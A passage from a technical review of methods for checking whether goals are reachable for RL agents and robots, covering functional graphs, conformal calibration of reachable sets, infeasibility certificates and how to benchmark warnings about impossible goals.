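The most direct way to check a reachability estimate is to let the agent try to reach the goal. A successful attempt proves the goal was reachable, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the goal may be impossible or the policy may just be bad at reaching it.

### Where a fixed policy ends up

In a small world without randomness, researchers can work out all of a policy's failures exactly. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) does this for agents that had learned goal-conditioned values in grid worlds. A trained agent always moves to the neighboring cell with the highest value, so for a given goal, each cell has exactly one next cell. A graph with this property is called a functional graph. Because the grid is finite, the agent either reaches the goal or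 returns to a cell it has already visited and repeats the same loop forever.

Take a corridor of five cells where the agent can move left or right and the goal is cell 5. Suppose the network overrates cells 1 and 2:

| Cell | Learned value | Next cell | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Loop between 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | Loop between 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2 | Loop between 1 and 2 |
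| 4 | 0.4 | 5 | Goal |
| 5 (goal) | 1.0 | stays | Goal |

From three of the four possible starts, the agent never arrives, although the goal is at most four steps away.

If we add a wall between cells 3 and 4, an agent that tries to move right from cell 3 will stay there. Cell 3 has a lower value than cell 2, so the agent still moves left. From every cell, the policy leads to the same next cell as before, so running it any number of times would not show whether the wall is there. But with the wall, no policy can get from cells 1, 2 or 3 to the goal.

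Dash trained 20 networks on an open grid of 8 by 8 cells and ran each from every cell to every other, or 4,032 pairs per network. The longest trip takes 14 steps and the agents had 16, so every goal was reachable in time. Yet the networks reached the goal for only 44% of pairs on average, with individual networks ranging from 26% to 67%. It would therefore have been a mistake to infer from any of these failures that the goal was unreachable.

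Most of the badly served goals could be recognised from the cells next to them. The agent has to enter the goal from a neighbouring cell, so if the policy doesn't move into the goal from any neighbour, it fails from every start. Dash counted a goal as failed if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of starts. These are the results for the 1,280 combinations of network and goal:

| Neighbours from which the policy enters the goal | Combinations | Average success | Failed goals |
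|---|---|---|---|
| At most half | 672 | 9.5% | 92.1% |
| More than half, but not all | 155 | 48.3% | 27.7% |
| All | 453 | 91.5% | 0.9% |

A rule that predicts failure for every goal in the first row found 93% of the failed goals. Within a single network, the average AUROC was 0.965. Dash also tried another learning rule, different training goals, a larger grid and a grid with a narrow passage. In each case, at least 83% of the flagged goals failed, and the rule found at least 86% of the failures.

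The rule misses failures that happen far from the goal. In the corridor, the goal's only neighbour leads into it, but most starts end up in the loop at the other end. In 54% of the maps across all five settings, at least half of the cells led into the same loop or dead end, and the average success rate in those maps was 7%. Success fell with distance, but goals at similar distances could have very different maps.

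The method needs a list of all states and their neighbours, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. Dash acknowledges that continuous states and random policies would require approximations.

### A value whose sign marks success

In larger worlds, researchers can only run the policy from a sample of states. Some of this work concerns reach-avoid problems, where an agent has to reach a target without breaking a constraint on the way. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024), for example, a drone has to overtake another on the way to a gate without entering the downdraught from the other drone's propellers.

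Let r(x) be positive if state x is in the target, and c(x) positive if x satisfies the constraints. If a policy leads through the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, its value over T steps is

V(x₀) = max over t ≤ T of min[ γᵗ · r(xₜ), min over k ≤ t of γᵏ · c(xₖ) ].

This is positive exactly when the agent enters the target within T steps without first breaking a constraint. The correct threshold is therefore always zero, whereas a learned distance needs a new threshold for each network.

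Discounting brings the value of a late success close to zero, so a small error can give the network's estimate the wrong sign.

Li, Lee and colleagues define their value for the best policy against the worst disturbance, and prove that its sign is correct for any discount factor between 0 and 1. A network only approximates this value. Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the learned value of a state may also differ from what the agent achieves when it follows the learned policy.

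### Correcting the boundary with chosen attempts

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, correct such errors with a small number of simulated attempts, or rollouts. They leave the policy as it is and improve h, an estimate of that policy's value:

1. Draw a pool of several thousand random states, without running the policy from any of them.
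2. Run the policy from about 100 other random states, the calibration states, and record the true values.
3. Score each pool state for how likely h is to have the wrong sign there. The score is highest where h is close to zero.
4. Compare the scores with h's actual errors on the calibration states, and raise them by a margin large enough to cover most of those errors.
5. Run the policy from the pool state with the highest raised score, and refit h.
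6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every remaining pool state has a raised score below a threshold.

States near the boundary would always score high, so Deglurkar and colleagues also shrink the scores by 5% each round. To keep the procedure from stopping too early, the margin stays large while h has the wrong sign for too many calibration states.

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − β − δ over the random draws,

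P(h has the wrong sign at a new random state) ≤ ε̄ + α + ε_α.

The margin in step 4 may fail to cover a share α of errors, and ε_α allows for the limited number of calibration states. ε̄ is small if the procedure picked few states from a large pool. The procedure would have produced the same h from those few states alone, so if 40 of 4,000 states determine h, one more random state would rarely have changed it. β is the chance of drawing unrepresentative calibration states, and δ is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative pool.

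In the simplest tests, the right-hand side was 0.099 and β was 0.1, so with about 90% confidence, h had the wrong sign for at most 9.9% of states. This limit applies to the overall share of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected states combined, so if the policy succeeded from only 5% of states, an h that rejected every state would still meet it.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which sets error margins using examples held back from training. Conformal prediction normally requires that h not depend on those examples, but here the examples influence which pool states the procedure picks. Deglurkar and colleagues consider this dependence weak because they fit h only to pool states.

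### Results in a drone race

Two earlier methods serve as the comparison. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, tighten the cut-off on the learned value until no rollout from an accepted state fails. To limit the share of wrongly accepted states to ε with confidence 1 − β, the final round needs

N ≥ (2/ε) · (log(1/β) + 1)

rollouts, which comes to 75,683 for ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) allow some rollouts to fail and weaken the guarantee accordingly. In a collision-avoidance problem, lowering the guaranteed safety from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the accepted region by 45%.

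The state in the drone race consists of 12 numbers. Deglurkar and colleagues held most of them fixed and let two, three or four vary. These are the upper limits on the error, where lower is better:

| Numbers that vary | Active calibration | Lin and Bansal, no failures allowed | Lin and Bansal, some failures allowed, best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
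| 4 | 0.212 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The older methods have lower limits, but these cover only wrongly accepted states. The limits in the last column required the most rollouts. Active calibration used fewer rollouts than every alternative except one, which wrongly rejected more states. The older methods can only move the cut-off, so they worked less well in parts of the state space that training had rarely covered, where the learned boundary had the wrong shape. The comparison excludes runs in which active calibration needed more than 70 rounds.

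Picking pool states at random took about as many rollouts as picking them near the boundary and gave nearly the same guarantee, but the resulting estimates tended to be less accurate. The guarantee is therefore of little use for judging which of two estimates is better.

### One policy's failure and true impossibility

Rollouts can prove that a goal is reachable, but not that it is unreachable. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) define a good starting state as one from which some policy can safely reach the target. They test states by running their learned policy, and a success shows that the state is good. Because another policy might succeed where theirs fails, their drone switches to a different controller in states without a certificate. They also note that their guarantees hold for randomly drawn test states, not for the states the drone encounters in flight.

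These methods also use a fixed target. To cover many goals, researchers could draw a random goal with each random state, but a 10% limit on the average error would allow the estimate to be wrong from every start for one goal in ten. The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of goals users choose differs from the mix in the test. According to *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), weighted conformal prediction can correct for such a change, but only if the likelihood ratios, which measure how much more or less common each case has become, are known. Nobody knows these ratios for the photographs that users will supply.

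Adding more samples is an inefficient way to close these gaps. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that an estimate can cover nearly all the probability and still miss a reachable region far from the rest. In the worst case, the number of samples needed for a given geometric accuracy grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 12 dimensions, halving the permitted error multiplies that number by about 4,000.

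Proving a goal impossible requires ruling out every policy. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, do this for robot arms among known obstacles. They look for a surface that separates the start from the goal and consists only of arm positions that touch an obstacle. Any continuous movement from start to goal would have to cross that surface. Their program certifies impossible goals within seconds for an arm with four joints and in under four minutes for one with five. It works at a limited resolution, so it can overlook a narrow gap. It also considers only fixed obstacles, so it wouldn't detect that a goal is impossible because a cup is missing.

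A failed exhaustive search can provide statistical evidence that a goal is unreachable. *CPNav* (2026) describes a robot that looks for an object in an unfamiliar building and discards unpromising moves. If a route exists, the robot finds it with a probability of at least 1 − α, provided that the building resembles those used for calibration, the robot carries out its moves reliably, and it has enough time to try every move it kept. With α = 0.1, at most 10% of searches for reachable objects would fail. This limits false alarms, but the robot has to finish searching before it can report that the object is out of reach.

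### Measuring warnings about impossible goals

A test of warnings given before the agent acts needs goals whose status is certain, and should report missed impossibilities and false alarms separately:

| Goals to include | How to establish the answer | Error to report |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable, grouped by number of steps | A recorded or computed route | False alarms at each distance |
| Reachable, but unlike the training data | A demonstration by a person or another agent | False alarms |
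| States that cannot exist | The rules of the world | Missed impossibilities |
| Real states that are blocked from this start | Exhaustive search, or a deliberate change such as removing an object | Missed impossibilities |
| Reachable, but not within the budget | The shortest route | Missed impossibilities at each budget |

Averages over different goals can hide large failures. If 90 of 100 reachable goals are nearby and a test rejects only the ten distant ones, its false-alarm rate is 10% overall but 100% for distant goals. Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference between benchmarks of impossible tasks for software agents. They made the tasks impossible by taking ones that several agents had solved and removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. One language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrongly continued with 29% of the impossible tasks from one benchmark and 99% of those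 from another.

Their labels also contain some errors. When people checked 283 of the altered tasks, they confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. On the rest, an agent could be right to continue and still be marked wrong.

Researchers also need to record why an agent did nothing. *Search, Ground, Plan* (2026) scores possible and impossible robot tasks separately, but counts an impossible task as handled correctly whenever the robot commits to no plan. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't distinguish a robot that recognised the task as impossible from one that ran out of options or produced no output.

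The number of trials determines how low an error rate the test can establish. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, give a bound for k errors in M independent trials. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most the value e that solves

Σ from j = 0 to k of (M choose j) · eʲ · (1 − e)ᴹ⁻ʲ = 0.05.

With no errors, this becomes (1 − e)ᴹ = 0.05. Ten trials without an error, as with S-JEPA's arm and the absent objects, put an upper limit of 26% on the error rate. A limit of 5% takes 59 trials without an error, and a limit of 1% takes 299. These numbers apply to each kind of goal and each distance separately, so showing a false-alarm rate below 5% at five distances takes at least 295 reachable goals. Trials that researchers used to choose the threshold don't count towards these totals.
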